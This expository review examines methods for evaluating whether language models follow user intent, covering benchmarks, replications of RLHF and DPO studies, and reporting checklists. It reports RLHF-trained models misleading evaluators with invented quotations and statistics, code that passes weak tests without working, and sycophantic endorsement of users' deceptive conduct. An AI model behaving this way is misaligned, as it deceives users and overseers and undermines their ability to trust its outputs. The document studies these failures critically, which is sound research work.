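To test for unstated wishes, researchers need cases where most people would agree on what the user wanted. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which an agent operates a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but each person would hear only one stereo channel, and the phone's balance setting favors the right ear. To pass, the agent has to find these settings, switch to mono, center the balance and leave the podcast playing.

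Other scenarios involve deleting files that have no backup, forwarding private comments to a vendor, or overlooking a user's poor eyesight. Two reviewers checked that each hidden requirement was discoverable and reflected a shared expectation rather than the author's personal habit. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion, usually three to five.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, passed 48.3% of scenarios, give or take about seven points. It met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario, so it came close to passing many of the scenarios it failed. In the partial failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, agents often acted on what they could see at the start without looking for more context.

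When the test set was built, a language model rewrote scenarios that other models had solved until one of those models failed. The final set kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The 48.3% therefore does not estimate how often a model misses what ordinary users want. The set is suited to comparing models, although it may be unfairly hard on the models used to select it.

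In one of those comparisons, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. Scenario selection doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5 was one of the models that a scenario had to defeat to be included, which should have lowered its score. Differences in settings might explain some of it. Even so, a developer can't assume that a later version follows intent better because it is better at mathematics or coding.

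A low score on hidden requirements can also mean that the model couldn't have done the task even with full instructions. Giving each model a vague and an explicit version of the same request distinguishes this from a failure to infer the requirements. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) did this with 653 questions that people had posted with photos on Korean websites. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about removing the metal fitting left after someone takes a white hook off the ceiling. The explicit wording raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped GPT-5 less than the rewording did.

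Part of that gain probably has nothing to do with intent. The rewriting model could search the web and describe the photo, so some explicit questions contain facts that the person asking may not have known. For a question about baby dragons, the rewrite named the video game and the quest, which gave the answering model part of the answer.

The same design would work well for shortened emails, where the only addition to the prompt would be "keep the deadline". Suppose an old model keeps the deadline in 95% of emails when told to and in 60% when not told, and a new model does so in 97% and 85%. Both models can keep a deadline, but the new one is much better at working out that it should. A test that always included the instruction would miss most of that improvement.

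Researchers should report both scores, not just the gap between them, because a weak model may have few points to lose. In Choi and colleagues' data, the smaller models gained the most from explicit wording. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found nearly the opposite with agents that write research reports: those with higher scores on complete requests generally lost more points when the requests became vague. For a large share of the requests, leaving out even one key detail lowered coverage of what the user needed. Removing the intended scope did more damage than removing a preference. The paper found no sign that vaguer requests led the agents to invent more facts, so a test for hallucinations wouldn't have detected the problem.

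### Scoring each part of a request

An overall score can hide a missing detail, such as a deadline left out of a well-written email. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often this happens. Each of 30 tasks in travel, business and technical writing had a full prompt that covered eight aspects of the request, including its purpose, its audience and the amount wanted. Peng removed each aspect in turn, except the task itself, which gave eight versions of every prompt, including the full one. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs.

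DeepSeek-V3 gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, then scored how faithfully it matched each aspect of the full prompt. Among the Chinese outputs, 25.7% received a 5 overall but scored below 0.8 out of 1 for fidelity. Among the 634 English outputs with complete scores, 58.6% did. One business analysis received a 5 but contained none of the methods specified in the full prompt.

These percentages probably overstate how often models ignore what users ask for. Seven of every eight prompts lacked a detail that the fidelity score still counted, so a model could lose points for not guessing a detail it was never given. Peng predicted that the score would fall when a detail was removed from the prompt, but this held in only 17% of the Chinese analyses and none of the English ones. Peng attributes this to models filling gaps with generic content, but it might equally mean that the score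 isn't very sensitive to the details it is supposed to track.

Two people checked 60 of the outputs. They gave an average overall score of 3.12 to the 25 outputs that the judge had scored 5 overall but low on fidelity, and 3.90 to outputs that the judge had rated highly on both measures. The difference linked to missing details is therefore about 0.8 points, and the rest of the 1.88-point gap with the judge reflects their stricter scoring overall. The two people agreed with each other on overall scores no better than chance (a kappa of 0.006).

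People's fidelity scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the judge's, compared with 0.25 for overall scores. Part of this gap may arise because the judge gave 49 of the 60 outputs an overall score of 5, which left little variation for people's scores to match. Asking about each part of a request separately is still good practice because the answers show which part is missing. Peng's study is only weak evidence of how many outputs with perfect scores contain a failure.

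### Guessing or asking

A model can reasonably infer that a client needs to know the deadline. But whether the story about the supplier should stay depends on whether the client is already angry about the delay, which the model can't tell from the email. In that case, following the user's intent means asking, or at least stating the assumption.

Newer tests distinguish in their scoring between details an agent can infer and details the user must supply. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, labels each missing detail as something the agent can work out from the user's history or something it must ask about. *π-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated user with a list of hidden wishes and records whether the agent inferred each one or the user had to provide it. This matters because two agents can write equally good emails even if one of them had to ask the user five questions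 first.

A clarification test has to penalize unnecessary questions too. If half of the requests in a test are ambiguous, a model that questions every request will ask whenever it should, but it will also annoy users with unnecessary questions about the other half. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often a model asks when a question is needed and how often it proceeds when one isn't, much as they need both sensitivity and specificity for a judge model.

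Agents seem to ask users for clarification too rarely. In *AM-Bench* (2026), unclear constraints made agents less likely to stay within the user's limits, yet the agents seldom asked about them. The paper recommends that users specify which data an agent may open and which changes need approval.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave open models planning puzzles in which a person had told a robot only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the person expected the robot to carry out, which offered clues to the missing goals. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, found 75% of the hidden goals in puzzles about planetary rovers, and identified exactly the right set in 56% of those puzzles. In puzzles about stacking blocks, the figures were 44% and 27%.

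None of the models asked a question, but the prompt had told them to name the person's goals in a single answer. When Sikes and Sreedharan instructed the models to ask questions first, with another language model answering as the person, the models did much better on some types of puzzle. This suggests that models can use the answers when prompted to ask. A real user might be less patient than the simulated one, or might not know the answer.

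### Rewording the same request

Two users can want the same thing and say it differently. One types "make this shorter" and the other "my client never reads long emails". A model that follows user intent should shorten the email for both, and should respond differently to a user who wants a friendlier email.

Kunievsky and Evans turned this into a measurement by asking why a model's answers vary. They divide the variance of the answers into a share that comes from differences in intent, a share that comes from phrasing, and a residual share that remains when the same prompt is repeated. With *v* for the value of an answer, *I* for an intent and *p* for a phrasing of it, the parts are

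$$\text{intent} = \operatorname{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)$$

$$\text{phrasing} = \mathbb{E}_I\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big]$$

$$\text{residual} = \mathbb{E}_{I,p}\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid p)\big]$$

and dividing each by the total variance turns them into shares that add up to 100%.

Suppose there are two intents, each phrased two ways, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The phrasings of intent A score 2 and 4, and both phrasings of intent B score 7.

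1. The average is 3 for intent A and 7 for intent B, and the overall average is 5. Each intent lies 2 points from the overall average, so the variance due to intent is 2², or 4.
2. Within intent A, each phrasing lies 1 point from the average of 3, which gives a variance of 1. Within intent B the variance is 0. The average of the two is 0.5.
3. The total is 4.5. Intent accounts for 4/4.5, or 89%, and phrasing for 0.5/4.5, or 11%.

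If repeated answers to the same prompt added a variance of 0.5, the total variance would be 5 and the shares would become 80%, 10% and 10%.

Kunievsky and Evans applied this to 24 kinds of estimation question about topics such as travel and personal finance. Each had 12 versions with different details, which served as the intents, and 10 phrasings. They produced the phrasings by translating the question through several languages and back into English. They asked five Llama and Gemma models for 25 answers to each prompt and collected about 1.8 million answers. Intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two smallest models and about 50% for the three larger ones. Gemma 3 12B did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B, which is nearly six times its size.

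The larger models also reacted more to phrasing. The two smallest models had the highest ratios of intent to phrasing, but mainly because most of their variation was random and they barely responded to the request. Kunievsky and Evans therefore combine that ratio with the intent share into one index, on which the larger models score higher.

The shares also depend on which intents the researcher picks. If both phrasings of intent B scored 17 instead of 7, intent would account for 99% of the variance, even though the model's scores would still vary just as much between phrasings of intent A. So the shares for two models are comparable only if both models answered the same questions.

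The method's main limitation is that it measures consistency, not correctness. If the right answers in the example were 7 for intent A and 3 for intent B, the model would have them the wrong way round, but its shares would still be 89% and 11%. Kunievsky and Evans say plainly that they measure consistency, and give the example of a model trained on data from 2020 that answers questions about the economy in 2023 with the same outdated figures however the user words them. A model that deleted the deadline from every email, whatever the wording, would also be perfectly consistent. The method is useful for finding models that react to wording when they shouldn't, but whether the answers are good has to be checked separately.

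### When pleasing and helping come apart

Sycophancy probes use situations where a user or rater might approve of the worse response. Suppose the user has already shortened the email, lost the deadline in the process, and asks, "This is fine to send, right?" Agreeing would please the user, but it would be more helpful to point out the missing deadline. OpenAI had no such test when it released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

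A common probe for sycophancy starts with a question that has a known answer. After the model answers correctly, a simulated user objects without offering any evidence, and the researchers record whether the model changes its answer. In Naveed and Fain's experiment with this kind of pushback, telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised its score by 22 points without any additional training. To credit a new training method with reducing sycophancy, a developer therefore has to give the newly trained model and the baseline the same system prompt.

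The probe also needs cases where the user's objection is right. Suppose an old model gives in to 40% of wrong objections and accepts 90% of right ones, while a new model gives in to 10% and accepts 50%. A test with only wrong objections would show a large improvement, but users who correct the model's real mistakes would be considerably worse off, because the new model mostly just resists objections more, whether they are right or wrong. For the email, the matching control is a draft with nothing missing, where the right response is "yes, send it".

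Questions about a user's own conduct rarely have a known correct answer, so researchers compare the model's responses with people's. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The human responses are a sensible reference point, but they can be wrong because strangers can be too harsh. Some users who describe a quarrel want comfort rather than judgment. Agreement is most clearly a failure to follow intent when the user has asked for an honest assessment or needs the answer to be true.

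### Passing tests and getting code merged

Programming has the most developed probes because a model's code can be run automatically. A benchmark gives an agent a real bug report, then runs tests to check whether the bug is fixed. But software maintainers also want the change to be readable, fit the rest of the code, include its own tests and break nothing else, and they seldom write all of this in the bug report.

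*TestJack* (2026) looked for behavior that a benchmark's reference solution implements but its tests never check. Some of this behavior was implicit, meaning the prompt didn't state it. If a reader couldn't have inferred a requirement, the prompt is at fault and the agent shouldn't lose credit. An agent may also recognize a requirement and skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behavior and many agents are instructed to change as little as possible. A low rate of meeting unstated requirements therefore doesn't always mean the agent failed to understand them.

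In a 2025 METR study of 18 tasks from large open-source projects, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of its changes was ready to merge into the project as written. In 2026, METR had maintainers review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not respond to comments and try again, as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could eventually deliver.

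The coding company Cognition launched the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also harder for outsiders to check whether the grades match what maintainers would decide.

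Willingness to merge is a judgment, so it brings back some of the disagreement and taste that tests avoid. But maintainers are much closer to being the users than a paid rater comparing two drafts of someone else's email, because they know what the project needs and have to maintain the code afterward. When a paper claims that a new coding model better follows intent, the share of test-passing changes that maintainers would merge is more informative than a test score one point higher. Both models need to be given the same tasks, and the maintainers must not know which model wrote which change.

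## What happened when instruction-tuning and RLHF results were tested again

Even in a careful comparison, the result can come from luck, an unreported detail or a bug. Replication (repeating a study with the same or new materials to see whether its result holds) catches some of these problems. Researchers have repeated or re-examined several well-known results on instruction tuning and RLHF, and some of those results held up much better than the conclusions people had drawn from them.

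*Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (Cohen, Xia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three things that a second study can reproduce. A value is a number, such as an 85% win rate. A finding is a relationship between numbers, such as the new model winning more often than the baseline. A conclusion is a broader claim inferred from the findings, such as "the new model follows user intent better". If a second team gets 70% instead of 85%, the value has changed but the finding still holds. If the team also discovers that the winning responses were merely longer, the finding still holds but the conclusion is in doubt.

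Reported values can change even when researchers check their own work. Cohen and colleagues published two figures for how often negation occurs in the same collection of texts, and the figures differed by a factor of about two. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that, in attempts to reproduce 120 scores, 60 came out the same, 12 were better, 22 were worse, and 26 runs failed. In another project the review covers, most teams gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a result had reproduced, but they disagreed about how close the numbers had to be.

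### Imitation models

In early 2023, developers began instruction-tuning small open models on responses from ChatGPT instead of responses written by people. Vicuna's developers announced that their imitation model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna's approach on imitation models they trained themselves. These models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote they rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

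The 70% figure counts every tie as a success, so it isn't a win rate. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate could be anywhere from 35%, if all of the 70% were ties, to 70%, if none were.

The same kind of training did not improve scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding or problem solving. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

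| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations on many topics | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Imitation worked for a narrow task (last row), but broad imitation mostly transferred style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time. After the most training, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model copied the layout of ChatGPT's explanation of a learning algorithm but got the content completely wrong.

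These results refute the claim of near parity with ChatGPT, but not the claim that imitation training makes a base model follow intent better. Gudibande and colleagues found that base models often failed to follow instructions while imitation models stayed on task, and they list "instruction adherence" among the improvements from imitation. Their benchmarks were also poorly suited to detecting that improvement. On MMLU, the knowledge test, the prompt included five worked examples, so even the base model could see what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Some of the decline on factual questions may come from the conversational style the models had learned, since the scoring required an exact match.

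Still, a person who asks a factual question presumably wants a true answer. If intent includes truthfulness, as it did in the InstructGPT paper, the imitation models got better at following explicit instructions but not at the rest of what users intend. The human comparison was unlikely to reveal this. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably, but coding was one of the models' weakest areas. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so a judge model would not have exposed the problem either.

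### Rebuilding an OpenAI experiment

Outsiders can't repeat the InstructGPT study exactly because OpenAI didn't release the code and data behind its main results. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) retested an earlier OpenAI study (2020) that used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They chose summaries partly because these are short and their faults, such as invented facts, are easier to spot than faults in general instruction-following.

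"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" describes a reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarization. The training process was built from scratch and run on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. Larger models beat the human-written reference summaries more often, as OpenAI had reported, so that finding held with new code and new base models. The two larger models also outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The win rates can't be compared with OpenAI's published ones, because the judge was GPT-3.5 rather than people.

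This is good evidence that RLHF reliably improves what it trains for. It is weaker evidence about intent, because Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences collected by OpenAI. If those raters had overlooked something readers needed from a summary, the new models would have learned to overlook it too.

The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, several of which could affect a comparison without being mentioned in the description of that comparison. For example, programmers often use the same marker to end a response and to fill unused space in the training data. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the ending, and the model may never learn to stop. If only one model in a comparison has this problem, its score could rise or fall depending on whether the judge likes long responses. The original paper also contained a small error in its formula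 for the reward model's starting weights, which Huang and colleagues noticed only because the published code was different.

### How much of the gain was length

RLHF often makes responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's benefit could come from the added length alone. They trained seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with artificially generated preferences.

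They sorted responses into groups by length, 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{R}_{b,\text{after}} - \bar{R}_{b,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here *b* is a length group, *n*ᵦ is the number of responses in it, *N* is the total number of responses, and *R̄* is the average reward. Suppose RLHF raises the reward of short responses from 1.0 to 1.1 and of long responses from 2.0 to 2.1. If the model also switches from almost all short responses to almost all long ones, its average reward rises from about 1.0 to 2.1. Only 0.1 of the 1.1-point gain, or 9%, comes from higher rewards for responses of the same length.

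Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The table shows the resulting win rates against the model before RLHF.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with RLHF | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
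| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low to take literally, because few responses before and after training had similar lengths, which left little to compare. In a version that kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%, though the total gain was also much smaller. On Stack, responses were already close to the maximum length, so RLHF had less room to raise reward by lengthening them.

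The length-only experiment casts more doubt on the usual interpretation of win rates, because a reward with no information about what people wanted produced almost the same win rates as one fitted to preference data. A paper that reported only the 58% win rate on WebGPT might have described it as progress in following intent.

However, length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, training with a length-only reward made the average response just 18 tokens longer, yet that model won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training toward a target length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest it may have encouraged more descriptive answers.

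The researchers traced much of the problem to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model matched 61.5% of the recorded preferences. When they balanced the training data so that longer responses no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had learned little about those preferences apart from length.

All the win rates came from simulated raters, which may favor length, and the models were small. So the study can't show how much of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised baseline was due to length. Users also sometimes want a longer response, such as when they ask about a difficult topic. But for someone who asked for a shorter email, a method that improves its score mainly by writing more makes the response worse.

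### New methods and untuned baselines

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y*_w is the preferred response, *y*_l is the rejected one, π is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under the model before training. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Training makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

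Researchers have since proposed many variants of DPO, usually with evidence that the new one beats the original. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, object that researchers often search for the best settings for the new method but compare it with DPO at fixed default settings. This credits the new method with any gains from the search.

The researchers searched a wide range of settings for DPO, a version that adjusts for response length (LN-DPO), and another variant, SimPO. At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly. SimPO won 51.1% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 47.5%. When the researchers compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO's share of wins fell to 44.3%. SimPO's main advantage was that it worked well with more settings. That helps a developer who can try only a few, but it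 doesn't show that SimPO produces a better model.

Even this search was not quite equal, because Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of the setting specific to DPO and 24 combinations of the two specific to SimPO. SimPO's small lead at the top may therefore be partly luck, as with the many versions that developers tested on Arena. A reward model, rather than people, did all the scoring.

Other tests gave similar results. *PORT* (2024) tuned DPO and three variants separately for school mathematics problems. DPO answered 58.9% correctly, and the variants scored between 54.6% and 56.4%. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) warns that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines.

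Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, conclude from a dense search across model sizes that developers need to tune DPO for the particular model, dataset and evaluation, so copying a baseline's settings from its original paper isn't enough for a fair comparison. When a paper attributes better intent-following to a new training method, readers need to know how many settings the researchers tried for the method and for the baseline, because the gain may come from the search rather than the method.

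### Repeating human evaluations

None of those tests asked new people to judge the responses. The ReproHum project's partner laboratories did this when they repeated published human evaluations of older language systems, such as programs that summarize or paraphrase text. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compiles the results.

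Repeating a study proved difficult. The organizers first tried to match every detail of the originals, then gave this up as "ultimately infeasible" and agreed on what to do where information was missing. They didn't have the resources to repeat whole studies, so each laboratory repeated the judgments of one quality on one dataset. In 2025 they offered experiments from 21 papers and received eight repeats, covering six of those papers. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes repeating a translation study for German but not Chinese, because the researchers lacked skilled annotators for Chinese.

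The original authors had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information, so these studies were probably easier to repeat than most. The table shows the results of the six experiments. The variation is roughly the spread of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average. Belz and colleagues call variation of up to about 10% good and variation above about 30% poor.

| What people judged | Pairs of systems ranked in the same order as before | Variation in scores |
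|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning | 6 of 6, in both repeats | 4.1 |
| How readable questions and answers were | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| How well rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
| Which of two summaries was better overall | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other | 33.9 |
| Whether both evaluators found an error in a definition | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

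In the repeat of the readability experiment, people scored all three systems 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale than in the original but ranked them in the same order, so the finding held. In the repeat of the study of rewritten sentences, the system that had originally come first came last.

The comparison of two summarization programs is the closest to a typical intent-following claim. The original evaluators preferred one program, a second group agreed by a smaller margin, and a third slightly preferred the other. Each experiment used four evaluators and fewer than 70 items, so chance could easily have produced the disagreement. If a paper had relied on only one of these groups, readers couldn't have known that results varied between groups.

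Belz and colleagues used judge models to help decide which repeat to believe, and the models' results agreed with those of the original study and the second group. This is weak evidence, because judge models can have the same biases as people. Belz and colleagues also stress that a laboratory whose results disagree may have done nothing wrong and simply recruited an unusual group. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) say more generally that identical experiments can give different results because of the sample of items or evaluators, or because of poor practice.

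Of the 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025, eight had variation below 10, 13 had variation between 10 and 30, and five had higher variation. A conclusion can still hold when the variation is in the middle range. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated a comparison of explanations for fact-checking verdicts and found support for the original paper's main conclusions. The variation for that experiment, including a second repeat, was 28.

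Evaluations tended to reproduce better when they used more people, and when they asked people to choose between outputs rather than score each one. The experiments differed in many other ways, so these patterns don't prove that changing the design would help. The two highest figures came from studies in which people counted items such as contradicted facts. When such errors are rare, a small change in the count is a large percentage change, so these figures are only a weak argument against counting specific failures. They are a reason to have more than one or two people do the counting.

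### Did RLHF teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) posed the most serious challenge to using human approval as evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they reported that RLHF made people more likely to approve a model's answers, even though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

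In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

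| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators' specificity, as defined earlier for judge models, fell from 53% to 30% in the first row. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues argued that this happened under standard RLHF, without anyone trying to make the models mislead people.

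In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged that last claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had intended to build on the study, and when they ran its code for the reading task with the general reward model, they got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

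The cause, they suspected, was that the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, when the passages averaged around 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model that can answer 13% of questions and must guess between two options on the rest will be right about this often:

$$0.13 + 0.87 \times 0.5 \approx 57\%$$

The model started at about 52% accuracy, so training had little room to improve it. The reward model had no access to the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Wen and colleagues checked their training code by rewarding true correctness instead, accuracy improved. That suggests the algorithm worked, but not that the model had enough of the passage to do well.

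Repeating the original run could not have revealed the error by itself, because the repeat used the same code. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) notes that bugs can persist even when results reproduce, and lists this among the field's recurring problems.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Reward and accuracy now increased together during training, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. In the original, accuracy was about 50% after training.

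To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the cut passages alone don't explain the original decline. The new base model or the added reasoning may have contributed, but the researchers didn't test these separately. Their summary still attributes the original effect in simulation entirely to the missing information, which is more than this experiment supports.

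Chandna and colleagues also defined the effect as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy, whereas the original paper's main result was a rise in approval with almost no change in accuracy. If the reward rose in the run with shortened passages while accuracy stayed near chance, people might still have approved more of the answers even though the answers were no more accurate. Only a new human study could settle that, and they didn't run one.

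The researchers who ran the retest are open about its limits. They corrected only one of the three settings, because their academic computing budget allowed one run at a time, each taking about three days on eight processors. They don't dispute that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the original study doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has that effect.

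Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design. The team argued that real evaluators don't have time to check long articles, and that many companies also cut long texts to save computing power. It still regards the study as an example of unintended deception, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as one.

The argument about time has some merit, since nobody can read a passage that long in three minutes. But the human evaluators, unlike the reward model, could look up a quotation in the passage. Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentioned the restriction, and that judges in the earlier work Wen's team cited had other aids for checking an argument. Readers of the original paper would reasonably have assumed that the model was given enough of the passage to answer.

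The human results in the reading task are therefore better evidence of what can happen when the reward model can't check answers than of what RLHF usually does. They still matter for intent-following claims, because a developer with the same bug who measured only approval would have seen it rise by 6 to 9 points and had no reason to suspect that accuracy hadn't improved.

The programming result had the largest rise in approval and is the least tested. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. They did not retrain that model without those limits.

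## A reporting standard for claims about user intent

Wen and colleagues did not report that their code cut off most of each passage, and other researchers found out only because they had the code. Papers claiming that a model better follows user intent often look sound for the same reason, because they leave out the detail that matters. Several groups have written checklists of what authors should disclose, but none deals specifically with user intent, and each omits something that such a claim depends on.

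### Existing checklists

For studies with human raters, researchers can fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS). *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) has five parts: the paper and its materials, the systems, the outputs and evaluators, the qualities judged, and ethics. Authors report how many outputs people judged, how those outputs were selected, and the sample's statistical power. They also describe the evaluators' training and say whether any evaluators were also authors. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) revised the questions so that different teams would answer them more consistently. In the original version, the questions about the systems cover only their inputs, outputs, task and languages, so authors can answer them all without saying how carefully they tuned the baseline.

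Norman and colleagues propose a five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol for judge models. Researchers report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure as the main figure for agreement, and judge each pair in both orders. They repeat the judgments at least three times, and test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one built on preferences and one on correct answers. If the judge's repeatability is above 0.95, they also confirm that its position bias is below 10 points before calling it reliable. The 10-point cutoff is lenient, since a judge just below it could give nearly 60% of wins to whichever response came first. Because the protocol tests judges on public benchmarks, a judge can pass every step while its error rates on the two models the paper compares remain unknown.

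Fiedler's seven-item checklist fills that gap. Authors state what quantity they are estimating, whether they corrected it, and whether it describes one model or a comparison. They describe the calibration set and state which sources of random variation their intervals include. They also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's *J*, and how much *J* differs between the two models. Under the last item, authors should weaken their claim when these figures look bad. A checklist that only requires disclosure lets authors admit a problem and still make the same claim.

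Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, pay more attention to what a judge's score means. Their 45 questions cover what the judging criteria miss, whose values they embed, whether the researchers changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and when they stopped tuning. The question about changed criteria is especially useful for claims about intent, because a team could rewrite its definition of "helpful" until the judge favored the new model, then publish only the final wording. The cards set no pass marks, so authors still have to decide what their answers allow them to claim.

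Authors also complete checklists for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Dhar and colleagues compared both checklists with 22 concerns about evaluation that they collected from four decades of papers. The ACL checklist covered eight and the NeurIPS checklist six. Neither has an item on construct validity or experimental design, the category that includes confounded comparisons between models. An author could complete both without explaining why a preference counts as evidence of intent.

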